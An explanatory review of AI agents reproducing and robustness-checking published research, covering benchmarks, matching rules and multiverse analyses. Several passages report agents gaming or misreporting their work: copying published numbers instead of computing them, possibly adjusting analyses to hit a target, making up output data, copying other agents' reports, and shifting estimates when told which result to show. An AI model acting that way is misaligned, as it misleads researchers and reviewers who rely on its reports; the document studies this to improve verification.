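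Codex's overall score rose under the same prompt, and it failed to get a result on only 0.5% of tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that pressure to match the paper made it keep going after errors that would otherwise have stopped it. They may be right, but an agent that copied the answer whenever the code broke would show the same improvement.

The prompt could also do harm without any copying. If the economists' code gave 0.042 and the paper printed 0.050, an agent could change the control variables or drop some workers until it got 0.050. That number would come from a real regression with a real output file, so only someone who compared the agent's code with the economists' would notice the change. Alizadeh and colleagues describe this danger but didn't count how often it happened. They also worry about milder requests, such as asking an agent to "verify that these results reproduce",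 but they tested only the stronger wording.

A different design makes copying much harder. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) presents a workflow in which Claude reads the error messages and decides what to try next, while fixed program code does all the numerical work, running the regressions and comparing the coefficients with the published ones. In one example, a study of vote buying in Colombia, the workflow reproduced 31 of the 35 coefficients in the main regression tables. This took under four minutes, including extra statistical diagnostics. The other four depend on survey data that the author couldn't post, and the workflow left them unmatched.

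### What counts as a match

Even when an agent has honestly run the code, someone has to decide how close its number must be to the published one. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, a 2026 benchmark whose preprint is forthcoming, shows how much that decision can matter. It uses 16 articles from *Psychological Science* that had already passed the journal's own check by people. The agents had the manuscript, the data and the authors' code, and had to reproduce "targets", groups of values that the article reports together. A target counts as reproduced only if every value in it matches.

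| Scoring rule | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A value may also match by rounding to the printed figure | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A value must fall within a fixed tolerance | 57.4% | 69.9% |

Suppose an article prints 0.05 and the agent computes 0.0523. The two values agree when rounded to two decimals but differ by almost 5%, so a rule that allows a 1% gap would fail the agent. For about 55% of the values in the benchmark, the fixed tolerance was tighter than the article's rounding. Such a rule penalises agents most when they report extra decimal places, while an agent that writes 0.05 will pass whether it rounded its own result or copied the article's. The organisers required a link from each value to the command that produced it, though they concede they can't fully exclude copying.

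The rounding rule makes more sense, since nobody can reproduce digits the authors didn't print. But GPT-5.5's lead under that rule is small, and the confidence intervals overlap. With one attempt per task and only 16 articles, the benchmark gives little reason to prefer either agent.

Its scores are well below the 93.4% that Claude Code achieved with the same Opus 4.6 model. One reason is that targets average more than three values each, and Opus 4.6 matched 83.7% of the individual values. The rules also allowed only minor edits, such as changes to file paths, until the code had produced a complete set of numbers. People had already confirmed that these articles reproduce, so the agents must be responsible for most of the shortfall. GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these social science tests, so current agents may do better.

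A rule can also be too lenient because it compares too little. Xu and Yang count a paper as fully reproducible if every coefficient in its main regression tables matches after rounding. They leave out figures and descriptive tables, and also standard errors, because papers report those inconsistently and some depend on random draws. Suppose the economists' code clustered by town but the paper printed the unclustered standard error. The code would give a coefficient of 0.050 with a standard error of 0.030, while the paper would show 0.050 and 0.020. The workflow would record a full match even though only the published result would be significant.

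### When a run fails

A failed run may be the fault of the agent or of the paper. REPRO-Bench, a 2025 benchmark based largely on the Institute for Replication's study of 110 articles, tests whether agents can tell which. The agent scores each of 112 papers from 1 to 4. A 1 means the main findings don't reproduce, a 2 means the code has minor errors that leave those findings intact, a 3 means there are differences in presentation, such as rounding, and a 4 means the main findings reproduce fully.

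The best agent in the original REPRO-Bench study gave the right score to 36.6% of the papers. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 44.6% with PaperRepro, a system that uses separate agents to set up the software, run the code and score the result. They used GPT-4o, one of the models in the 2024 experiment, so the gain comes from arranging an old model better. They also found 13 faulty entries in the benchmark, and after they corrected these, PaperRepro reached 50.9%. The gain is still modest, because a program that always answered "4" would be right for 45.5% of the papers in the corrected version (51 of 112).

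The published figures imply that PaperRepro gave 49 papers in the original benchmark a score of 1, and that 32 of those scores were wrong because the benchmark lists the papers' main findings as reproducible. In 14 of those 32 cases PaperRepro couldn't set up the software, and in seven it started from the wrong script or ran the scripts in the wrong order. It also did far worse on untidy packages. In the corrected benchmark, it scored 75.0% of the easiest papers correctly and 33.3% of the hardest.

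Newer agents raise fewer false alarms, so their failed checks are stronger evidence of a real problem. If 15% of papers don't reproduce, as the previous section supposed, a failed check by a ChatGPT-led team raises the probability of a real problem to only 22%. Claude Code got at least one task wrong on 22% of reproducible papers. Out of 1,000 papers, it would fail on all 150 that don't reproduce and about 187 that do, so a failure would raise the probability to 45%. People would have to recheck 337 papers instead of 684. This assumes that the agent reports every real failure, which an agent that copies from the paper won't do.

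Most failures happen before any code runs. Xu and Yang sampled 384 papers published between 2010 and 2025 in three leading political science journals. Of these, 109 had no posted replication package, and restricted data blocked another 24. Their workflow fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251, or 94.4%. Xu and Yang kept adding rules to the workflow as new packages broke it in new ways, so this rate is for a tool that people had adapted to such packages. The workflow also repaired coding errors in ten of the papers it counted as fully reproducible. Missing packages and restricted data account for 133 of the 147 papers that weren't fully reproduced, and a better agent wouldn't have helped with those.

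The journals' data-sharing policies made a bigger difference. Xu and Yang weighted the sample to represent all the quantitative papers in the three journals, and estimate that 29.6% were fully reproducible before the policies were adopted and 79.8% afterwards.

In machine learning, the obstacles include the price of computing. SAI, a group co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used agents to check all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article about the project, reports that SAI completed 105 reruns. SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper, and more than 80% in only eight papers. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* also reports eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims.

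These figures are not comparable with the 93.4% in social science, because nobody had confirmed beforehand that the ICML results could be reproduced, and many of the experiments never finished. Huxiu reports that the median rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI left out experiments that it hadn't run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. SAI estimated that fully rerunning a paper would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google's public prices, and more than $100,000 for 17 of the papers. Four papers could not be reproduced at any price because they relied on AI models that are no longer online.

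Some problems SAI found are easy for a person to confirm. One paper advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released trained 6.31%. Other failures are harder to interpret, because two agents can disagree about the same paper. In the summer of 2026, the AI company Hugging Face invited people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents, and an automated judge checked their records, according to its page *Reproducing ICML 2026*. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 51% of the 2,226 papers had at least one verified claim, and that independent teams reached conflicting results on 242. Those 242 are 11% of all the papers, but the rate must be higher among papers with more than one attempt, since only they could produce a conflict.

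### What still needs a person

An agent can rerun the code alone when the package is complete and public and the analysis runs on an ordinary computer, as most quantitative analyses in social science do. If the agent reports a match, a person should still find the number in the output file and read the log for any repair that changed the analysis. These checks take far less skill than getting the code to run, and they catch numbers the agent copied instead of computing, such as the 0.050.

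Papers with missing or restricted data need a person from the start. Someone has to write to the authors or apply for access and, if that fails, record that nobody could check the result. An agent that has read such a paper shouldn't make the final decision on whether its result was reproduced.

People are also needed when the agent's number differs from the published one, because on the figures above, the agent's mistake is about as likely a cause as an error in the paper. Mismatches will tend to come from packages with many scripts and poor instructions, which also take people the longest. For machine learning papers that are expensive to rerun, someone has to decide whether a full rerun is worth the money. A cheaper, smaller run can't settle whether the published number was right.

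## Can agents write a correct analysis when there is no code to run?

Agents can often write a correct analysis without code, but not reliably enough for people to trust a failed check on its own. In a 2026 test on 48 social science papers, the best agent wrote each analysis from a description and got the sign of the coefficient right 91% of the time. It missed the published coefficient by a wide margin in up to a fifth of cases, although people had already confirmed that these papers reproduce.

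This skill matters because a robustness check needs new code, and there is no published number to compare its result with. In the training study, adding each worker's earlier wage as a control should give 0.042 with a standard error of 0.019, which is still significant. But suppose 400 of the 4,000 workers have no recorded earlier wage, and the agent's code turns the blanks into zeros. The agent might then get 0.030 with a standard error of 0.021 and report that the result isn't robust. This report would look the same as one that had found a real weakness, even though the economists did nothing wrong.

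### Writing the analysis from a description

Re-implementation is the closest available test, because the agent has to write new code but the published numbers still supply the answers. Kohler and colleagues used 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had classed as fully reproducible. Their system has four steps:

1. A language model reads the paper and describes the data, the variables and the regressions in each table, without the results. A second model copies the tables and blanks out every number.
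2. An agent receives the description, the blank tables and the original data, and writes a Python script to fill in each table.
3. A program compares the agent's tables with the published ones, cell by cell.
4. Where they differ, another agent compares the new code with the authors' code to find out why.

The agent in the second step never receives the paper, its results or the authors' code. In early versions it could see the results, and it often copied them. Kohler and colleagues had a model search the agents' scripts for results typed in without any calculation. The model flagged 42 of 335 runs as suspect, but those runs earned lower grades than the rest, so typed-in numbers probably didn't inflate the scores.

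The test covered seven combinations of a model and a scaffold, the program that lets a model open files and run code. The best three matched the published sign for about 85% to 91% of coefficients, and the worst for 75%. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68%. For the best combination, GPT-5.4 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, over 80% of coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the published ones.

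These percentages leave out coefficients that the agents never produced. The best combination produced 86% of all the coefficients. If the missing ones count as failures, it got the right sign for about 78% and came within 1.96 standard errors for about 70%.

The scaffold mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.4 was also in the worst combination, which paired it with a simpler scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. With OpenCode, it made more than twice as many tool calls as any other combination and cost more to run.

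Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times each on 20 papers. Most tables received similar grades in all three runs, but individual coefficients were much less stable. In 25% to 32% of comparisons between two runs, the same agent's estimates of the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. In the training study, that would be a gap of more than 0.039 between two estimates of a coefficient of 0.050.

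Results from social science may not carry over to fields with harder computations. On *PRBench*, a 2026 benchmark of physics papers, the best agent scored 34% on average, and no agent got a whole paper right. The agents made mistakes in formulas, couldn't debug their simulations and sometimes made up output data.

### How one cell is graded

Kohler and colleagues give each number a letter grade for its distance from the published one:

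| Gap from the published number | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | A | 5 |
| 2% to 20% | B | 4 |
| 20% to 40% | C | 3 |
| 40% to 60% | D | 2 |
| 60% or more, or the wrong sign | E | 1 |
| No number produced | F | Left out of the average |

(Numbers very close to zero have a separate scale, because a tiny gap can be a huge percentage.)

Suppose an agent re-implements the training study and gets 0.031 where the paper has 0.050. The gap is 0.019, or 38%, so the cell gets a C. The gap is also 0.95 original standard errors, well inside the limit of 1.96, so the cell passes that test. But if the agent's standard error is the published 0.020, its estimate is only 1.55 standard errors from zero, p is about 0.12, and the economists' finding is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

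Averaging the grades for the whole table makes this even harder to see. The standard error gets an A, and so does the number of workers if the agent has all 4,000. If the table's only other number, a measure of how well the regression fits, is 6% off, it gets a B. The table's average is then (3 + 5 + 5 + 4) / 4 = 4.25 points, a B. Such grades are useful for comparing agents over thousands of cells, but they don't show whether a paper's conclusion still holds. Even by this standard, the best agents got an A on only about a quarter of the tables, and an A or a B on about 60%.

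### Vague papers or careless agents?

According to the analysis in the fourth step, the largest share of the mismatches arose because the papers left out or contradicted something in the authors' code. Agents' mistakes were the second most common cause, and they accounted for a fairly small share of the strongest agents' mismatches.

In one paper, the data recorded political parties as numbers, and the authors hadn't explained which number meant which party. Claude Code assumed that Democrats were 100, while OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Neither agent could tell from the description, but with the authors' code they could have checked in seconds. Some of the largest gaps had even more trivial causes, such as a table in dollars and a data set in cents.

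The share of mismatches caused by the papers is uncertain. People reviewed 53 of the mismatches and confirmed that 49 were real, but they agreed with the stated cause in only 33 of those 49 and were unsure about another ten. The estimate also depends on which model assigns the causes. In a comparison on 334 mismatches, GPT-5.4 attributed 33% to the agents and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 45%.

Whether a vague description or a careless agent causes an error, the effect on a robustness check is the same. All 48 papers reproduce when someone runs the authors' code, so these errors are not evidence against their findings. In the institute's study of 110 articles, 72% of the results stayed significant when people changed a reasonable choice. Suppose an agent runs 100 such checks, gets a fifth of them badly wrong, and every mistake makes the result insignificant. It would report the 28 genuine failures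 and about 14 false ones, so a third of the failures it reports would be its own mistakes. The error rate should be lower when the agent can adapt the authors' working code, since it has far less to write.

### A test on 324 finance papers

Agents have run robustness checks on a whole literature, mostly without the authors' code. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) covers 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments. A natural experiment is an outside event that researchers use in place of a real experiment, such as a pilot in which the US financial regulator changed short-selling rules for only some stocks. Dozens of papers may use the same event to study different outcomes.

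The agents used two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. For each paper, they rebuilt the data if necessary and tried to reproduce one main estimate. They then listed every choice in the analysis that could affect that estimate. The median paper had 26 choices, with 215 options in total.

Another agent, the "choice auditor", rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It picked the four to eight choices it judged most important and combined their valid and questionable options in every possible way. This produced a median of 192 specifications per paper and 62,409 across the whole study. A specification counted as supporting the paper's claim if its estimate had the same sign as the published one and p was below 0.10.

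Gao and Xiao tried to stop the agents from choosing analyses by their results. The agents that rebuilt the data could not estimate the effect, no agent checked its own work, and the choice auditor finalized the full set of specifications before any agent ran an alternative.

Of the 324 papers, 306 claimed an effect in a particular direction. The agents reproduced 42% of these papers' main estimates. An estimate counted as reproduced if it had the right sign, a p-value of at most 0.10 and, in most cases, a size within 25% of the published one. On average, 25% of a paper's specifications supported its claim. Another 43% had the right sign but weren't significant, and the rest had the opposite sign.

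### Fragile findings or faulty rebuilds?

It would be easy to read the 25% as a measure of how fragile finance research is. However, the average depends heavily on whether the agents had managed to reproduce the main estimate in the first place:

| | Claims | Average share of specifications that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate reproduced | 128 | 41% |
| Main estimate not reproduced | 176 | 14% |
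| All | 304 | 25% |

The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 of the 324 papers, and only eight of those packages included data. For the other 316 papers, the agents rebuilt the data, mostly from commercial and public databases as they stood in 2026, years after the authors had used them. The agents reproduced 15 of 18 estimates (83%) when they had some of the authors' material, and 113 of 287 (39%) when they had none. Eighteen papers are not many, and authors who share their files may also do more careful work, but the gap is very large.

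The rebuilt samples often differed from the originals. When Gao and Xiao could compare sample sizes for claims that the agents didn't reproduce, the rebuilt sample was more than 1% too large or too small in 87% of cases. When the work ended, the reviewing agents still saw fixable problems with the samples of 115 papers.

A further result shows more clearly what went wrong. Gao and Xiao counted how many choices each specification changed from the paper's own, and calculated how often the claim survived:

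| Choices changed | Main estimate reproduced | Main estimate not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 14% to 15% |
| One | 64% | 14% to 15% |
| Two | 57% | 14% to 15% |
| Three or more | 47% | 14% to 15% |

If a result is sensitive to the choice of analysis, support for it should fall as the choices change. Support fell this way for the claims that the agents had reproduced. It started at 81% rather than 100% mainly because the choice auditor often picked a different method for calculating p-values. For the other claims, support was already very low before the agents changed anything, and further changes made no difference, so the problem arose before the first robustness check. The cause could be the data, the agents' code or an unsound original result, and running another 192 specifications can't show which.

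The 41% is also an imperfect measure of robustness, because an estimate counted as reproduced only if it was significant in the agents' data, which favours claims with strong results. The true rate for these finance papers as a group is probably between 25% and 41%.

Gao and Xiao examined two other possible explanations for the low figure. One is that the agents used substitute data for 77 of the papers because they couldn't get at least one of the original sources. The agents reproduced 33% of the claims with substitute data and 45% of the others. But when Gao and Xiao compared papers on the same natural experiment, the gap shrank to five percentage points, which could easily be chance, and support across specifications was almost the same. The effect of substitute data was somewhat clearer when they also adjusted for the papers' other characteristics. Substitute data may explain some of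 the low robustness, but more than half of the estimates failed to reproduce even with data from the original sources.

The other possible explanation is that the choice auditor was too strict. It excluded at least one of the authors' choices in 259 of the 324 papers, usually because it considered the choice statistically invalid. An agent therefore ran a "companion grid" that restored these choices. Among the 251 claims with such a grid, average support rose from 23% to 26%, and it reached 28% in the specifications that used all the restored choices. So the auditor's strictness accounts for only a few percentage points, and some of that may come from restoring methods that were faulty.

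The agents' own mistakes are harder to measure. Auditing agents found critical errors in the code for 49 papers, and other agents corrected them all. But 108 serious problems remained, and 14 of them could have changed the estimates. The agents analysed each paper only once. In the test by Kohler and colleagues, repeated runs often gave quite different coefficients, so a second attempt might have put some papers in a different row of the first table.

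The study is more informative when it traces a failure to a particular choice than when it gives only an average, such as 25%, because a specialist can examine the choice. In 50 of the 306 papers, changing one choice reduced the share of specifications that supported the claim from at least half to 10% or less. One of these papers studied a law that states had adopted at different times. The agents tried three estimation methods designed for such cases, and the claim held in 100% of the specifications with one method, 81% with another and 2% with the third. A specialist can examine the third method and decide whether the agent set it up wrongly, whether it is too imprecise for these data, or whether it has exposed a real problem.

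### A correction that the agents read but didn't use

An agent can also go wrong when the paper contains the information it needs. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents try to reproduce a 2022 astronomy article by Rix and colleagues about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Every run confirmed that these stars cluster towards the centre, but the agents couldn't reproduce the reported spread of the stars, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years).

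Astronomers can work out a star's distance from its parallax, the tiny shift in its apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds. The measurements came from the Gaia space telescope and have a small systematic error, for which Rix and colleagues reported a correction of +0.02 milliarcseconds. For a star with a measured parallax of 0.125, the correction reduces the distance from 1 / 0.125 = 8.0 kiloparsecs to 1 / 0.145 = 6.9. The agents read the correction in the article but didn't apply it in a later calculation that needed it.

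Wang and colleagues then listed three ways to choose the stars, two ways to treat the area near the plane of the galaxy, and the options of applying the correction or not. All twelve combinations ran without trouble, and their results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one, which applied the correction, came close to 2.7. The agents made the connection only after these results showed how much the correction mattered.

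Only one of the twelve analyses reproduced the published value of 2.7. But six of them left out a correction that Rix and colleagues had printed, and there seems to be little reason to count those six against the published result. Five of the other six also missed 2.7, which shows a more genuine ambiguity. The article's selection rules gave the agents nearly 30,000 stars, while the original analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000.

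The one match doesn't prove that the agents found the original method, because one of twelve different analyses might land near the right number by luck. Wang and colleagues fixed all twelve in advance and say they didn't aim for 2.7, though they already knew that number from their first attempt. The evidence also comes from one quantity in one article, and their preprint has a placeholder instead of the AI models' names.

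Eleven of 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* had similar gaps, with the published material leaving open at least one choice that an agent needed to make to reach the reported number. This is a strict standard, and Wang and colleagues stress that such a gap doesn't mean a paper is wrong.

### When the agent also has to find new data

For a replication, the agent must also find suitable new data first. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 social science claims that people had already tried to replicate. It used older models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.

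With access to the web, GPT-5 found at least one of the needed data sources for 12 of the 19 claims, but all the needed sources for only three. Only about 7% of the links it returned were correct. The scoring was somewhat harsh because an agent earned credit only for the sources the human replicators had used, and another data set might have been just as suitable.

For the later steps, Nguyen and colleagues supplied the right data. In the main test they also supplied the human replicators' code, which the agents translated into Python where necessary. GPT-5 then reached the same verdict as the human replicators on 15 of the 19 claims. *ReplicatorBench* gives the number of claims that had replicated as 14 in a table and four in the text, but the published scores fit only a split of 14 and five. If the table is right, a program that always answered "replicated" would have been correct on 14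 claims, only one fewer than GPT-5.

On the same reading, GPT-5 identified all five claims that had failed but didn't confirm four of the 14 that had held up, so four of its nine negative verdicts were wrong. Its verdicts agreed less with the human ones when it had to write the code itself.

### Before a failed check counts against a paper

A person should first confirm that the agent gets the published coefficient, standard error and number of observations when it changes nothing. If it doesn't, anyone can report only that the agent didn't reproduce the result. If the authors' code exists, the agent should edit it instead of starting again, so that the person only has to read the changed lines.

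A match at this stage doesn't test anything the check adds. The agent that turned missing earlier wages into zeros would still get 0.050 without the new control, because the published regression doesn't use earlier wages. Someone has to look at the new variable, including its minimum, maximum and number of missing values.

If the agent fixes the mistake by dropping the 400 workers with no earlier wage, the coefficient may change because of the new control or because the sample is smaller. To find out which, the checker can run the published regression, without the new control, on the remaining 3,600 workers. If the coefficient is already lower than the published estimate, dropping those workers caused at least part of the fall, and the agent shouldn't report that the result depends on the control.

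Someone who knows the field also needs to check that the new analysis still tests the paper's claim and includes every correction in the paper. The astronomy agents had a working program and a plausible answer, so a reader who didn't know about the error in Gaia's measurements would have seen no sign of a problem in their output.

It is worth having a second agent repeat the check with its own code, because results vary so much between runs. If the two disagree, a failed check shouldn't count against the paper until someone has found out why they differ. If they agree, a random slip is less likely, but both may have made the same wrong guess about something the paper doesn't explain, such as which number stands for which party. A person then has to look in the authors' code or ask them.

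## Can agents propose robustness checks worth running?

For about $56 per paper, agents can list more reasonable checks than anyone could run, but it is much less clear whether they can pick out the few that matter. In a 2026 test on ten published papers, an agent rated the authors' main choice invalid in three of them. The study includes no specialists' opinions on those ratings, and when another company's model repeated the work, it reached a different verdict on four of the ten papers.

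### What makes a check informative

Suppose the economists in the training study had compared wages before and after the programme, and found that the average hourly wage rose from $20 to $22 in the 40 programme towns and from $20 to $21 in the other 40. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an effect of $1, or 5% of the starting wage. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It assumes that wages in the programme towns would also have risen by $1 without the programme, which nobody can observe directly.

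An informative check tests an assumption of this kind, answers the same question as the paper and uses a statistical method that suits the design. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) set three conditions for including a specification in an analysis that runs many of them, and *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) turns these into a rubric for agents. Each specification must be theoretically justified (it estimates the quantity the claim is about), be statistically valid and not duplicate another specification.

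Here are three checks that someone might propose for the wage comparison:

| Check | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the programme towns only with towns whose wages had grown equally fast in earlier years | $0.80 | Good |
| Calculate the same difference with a regression instead of by subtraction | $1.00 | Redundant |
| Compare the programme towns with ten extra towns that had the programme a year earlier | $0.30 | Invalid |

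The first check tests the assumption, because the effect would shrink if the programme towns had already been growing faster. The second check must give exactly $1.00, because the regression does the same subtraction. In the third check, wages in the ten extra towns are still rising because of their own programme, so subtracting that rise removes part of the effect the economists want to measure.

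Checking whether the programme helped people find jobs would answer a different question. Gao and Xiao's agents can keep such a check, but they label it and don't count it for or against the original claim.

The three conditions remove bad checks but don't identify the best ones. For example, leaving out everyone interviewed on a Monday would satisfy all three, but the claim doesn't depend on the day of the interview.

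### Counting specifications

A multiverse analysis runs every combination of the defensible choices, so three choices with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. For the wage comparison, suppose the choices are which towns to compare, whether to drop the top 1% of earners, and whether to cluster the standard errors by town. To keep the arithmetic simple, the standard error is always $0.44 with clustering and $0.25 without it:

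| Comparison towns | Top earners | Effect | Significant with clustering? | Significant without clustering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | Keep | $1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| All 40 | Drop | $0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Similar earlier growth | Keep | $0.80 | No | Yes |
| Similar earlier growth | Drop | $0.70 | No | Yes |

The result is significant in six of the eight specifications. But the programme came to whole towns at once, so valid standard errors have to account for towns, and those in the last column don't. Without that column, the result is significant in two of four specifications.

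Invalid options can also make a result look weaker than it is. If the checker clusters correctly but adds the ten towns that had the programme earlier as a third comparison group, both new specifications are insignificant and the share of significant results falls to two of six, or 33%. Redundant options also distort the share. Listing "all 40 towns" twice under different names would raise it to four of six, or 67%. The data are the same in every case, so a survival rate means little until someone has decided which options belong in the grid.

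Each additional two-option choice also doubles the size of the grid. According to *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to display such analyses, one of Simonsohn and colleagues' examples had 1,728 specifications, but their article plotted only 250 of them, the 50 most extreme and 200 picked at random.

### What 150 agents did with the same data

Gao and Xiao first ran a pilot to see whether agents would settle on a single best analysis. They gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent worked alone and tested six hypotheses, such as "trading volume has not changed". The design follows *Nonstandard Errors*, a 2024 study by Menkveld and colleagues in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses on one set of futures trades.

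The agents disagreed, mostly because they had made different defensible choices. Those that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be true, since fewer shares can change hands for more money when the price goes up. All 150 volume estimates were statistically significant, and the choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation between them.

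It is debatable whether this shows a fragile result. By the first of the three conditions, dollars and shares arguably answer different questions, and the hypothesis was too vague to settle which one to use. But agents also disagreed when measuring the same thing. One measure of market efficiency is the correlation between each price change and the next. Agents that ignored the sign of this correlation found a typical rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%.

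Two AI reviewers then rated each report and criticised its methods, and the agents revised their work. In this round 42% of agents changed a measure, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away.

Next, the agents saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that adopted the same kind of measure, the spread now fell by 80% to 99%. The volume results suggest that the agents were copying, because 87% of those that had counted dollars switched to shares and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches. They had already isolated the agents from one another because some had found and copied other agents' output in trial runs.

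So a second agent's agreement is worth little if that agent has seen the first one's answer. Repeated runs of one model can also agree because the model tends to make the same choice. Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 OpenAI Codex agents, and 34 of them counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A user who ran only Codex would have had little sign that this choice mattered.

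### Do agents consider fewer options than people?

All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data. None averaged the relative change from one period to the next, as 58% of the human teams did in Menkveld and colleagues' experiment. Gao and Xiao say their instructions may have encouraged a trend line, and the agents also had different data from the human teams.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, offer a closer comparison, because they used the human teams' own data and hypotheses. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repeatedly and compared its choices with those of the 164 teams. These are the shares for the hypothesis about market efficiency:

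| Choice | Human teams | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a trend line | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Use daily data | 32% | 1% |
| Trim or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Exclude certain days | 16% | 1% |

The AI runs clearly made a narrower range of choices than the teams, but their answers weren't always closer together. When Huang and colleagues compared the estimates as reported, the middle half of the AI estimates covered a narrower range than the teams' on three of the six hypotheses, the same range on one and a wider range on two. The AI's advantage looks much larger after they map each analysis onto a standard set of choices, which removes variation from anything outside that set.

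A narrower range of estimates isn't necessarily worse. Averaging daily relative changes and scaling the result up to a year introduces a bias that grows with the number of days. Menkveld (2026), in a post also called *AI "Errors"*, notes that some human estimates on this standardised measure fell below −100,000% a year, but none of the AI estimates did. He calls this a "benevolent" kind of AI error.

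In *AI "Errors": Discussion slides*, O'Donovan (2026) raises the more basic objection that some narrowing was to be expected, because the 164 teams were different people while the AI runs all used one model. He suggests adding other companies' models and explicitly asking for several plausible approaches.

That second suggestion matters most for robustness checks. The agents in Huang and colleagues' runs and in Gao and Xiao's pilot each had to choose an analysis, and nobody asked them to list the alternatives. An agent that never trims outliers in its own work might still propose trimming them when someone asks what else to try.

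### How the request changes the analysis

*When AI Analysts Disagree* cites four other 2026 studies as support for the pilot, but they measured different things. In the closest study, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran four models 4,946 times on three data sets, including a well-known one on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Each run tested one hypothesis, and an AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as unsound. Even the sound runs often reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis.

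Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and told others to search hard for support. The share that reported support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher in the second group, depending on the data set. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs in that group, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a stronger effect from such hints, with agents often reaching opposing conclusions when given opposing prior beliefs, so it isn't safe to assume that hints are harmless.

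In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) simulated price records for 50 hospitals, with a price rise built in after a merger, so that they could measure errors directly. They asked 14 models to analyse the records. Some prompts asked for the merger's effect on prices, and others began "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt tended to reduce their estimates most when asked to show no rise. A request to "show that this result isn't robust" could plausibly bias models against a published finding in the same way, though Allen and Peterson tested estimates, not lists of checks.

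In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models the same task a total of 480 times, using records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Even without pressure, identical settings produced different estimates, mainly because the models differed in how they sorted records, how they handled missing values or which files they left out. The models wrote their code in one go and couldn't correct it, so an agent might do better. But the result suggests that a list of checks should cover how a paper's authors prepared the data as well as which regression they ran.

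The fourth study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), is less relevant to the question. It tested 15 models on two benchmarks of agent tasks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. That is a reason to run an agent more than once, but it isn't evidence about how agents choose between defensible analyses.

### The ten-paper assessment

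The pilot agents kept rediscovering the same choices. Gao and Xiao therefore built a system in which one agent lists the options and other agents do the rest. It starts by reproducing the published estimates, and it did so for all ten papers. Four agents then do the main work:

1. A brainstorming agent reads the design, data and code and lists every plausible option, including ones it suspects are wrong.
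2. A validation agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It selects the four to eight most important choices and decides how to calculate the p-values before anyone has seen a result.
3. An implementation agent writes and runs the code for the resulting grid.
4. A review agent checks the code and can send it back.

The ten papers came from the archive of a leading management journal, and Gao and Xiao call them Papers A to J to protect the authors. Five were drawn at random from a single year. Gao and Xiao had picked three others while building the system and chose the last two for their subject, so the results can't show how often the journal's papers are fragile.

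The brainstorming agent listed 1,857 options, of which the validation agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The grids contained 1,755 specifications in total. A specification supported a paper's conclusion if its estimate had the published sign and p was below 0.05 by the method the validation agent had chosen:

| Paper | Same sign as published | Conclusion survives |
|---|---|---|
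| A | 100% | 30% |
| B | 72% | 9% |
| C | 95% | 3% |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% |
| E | 22% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 100% | 67% |
| F, second analysis | 68% | 20% |
| G | 95% | 17% |
| H | 77% | 0% |
| I | 64% | 10% |
| J | 93% | 47% |

*When AI Analysts Disagree* says survival ranged from unanimous to zero, but its table shows unanimous support only for the sign of the effect. The highest survival rate for any paper's conclusion was 78% of specifications.

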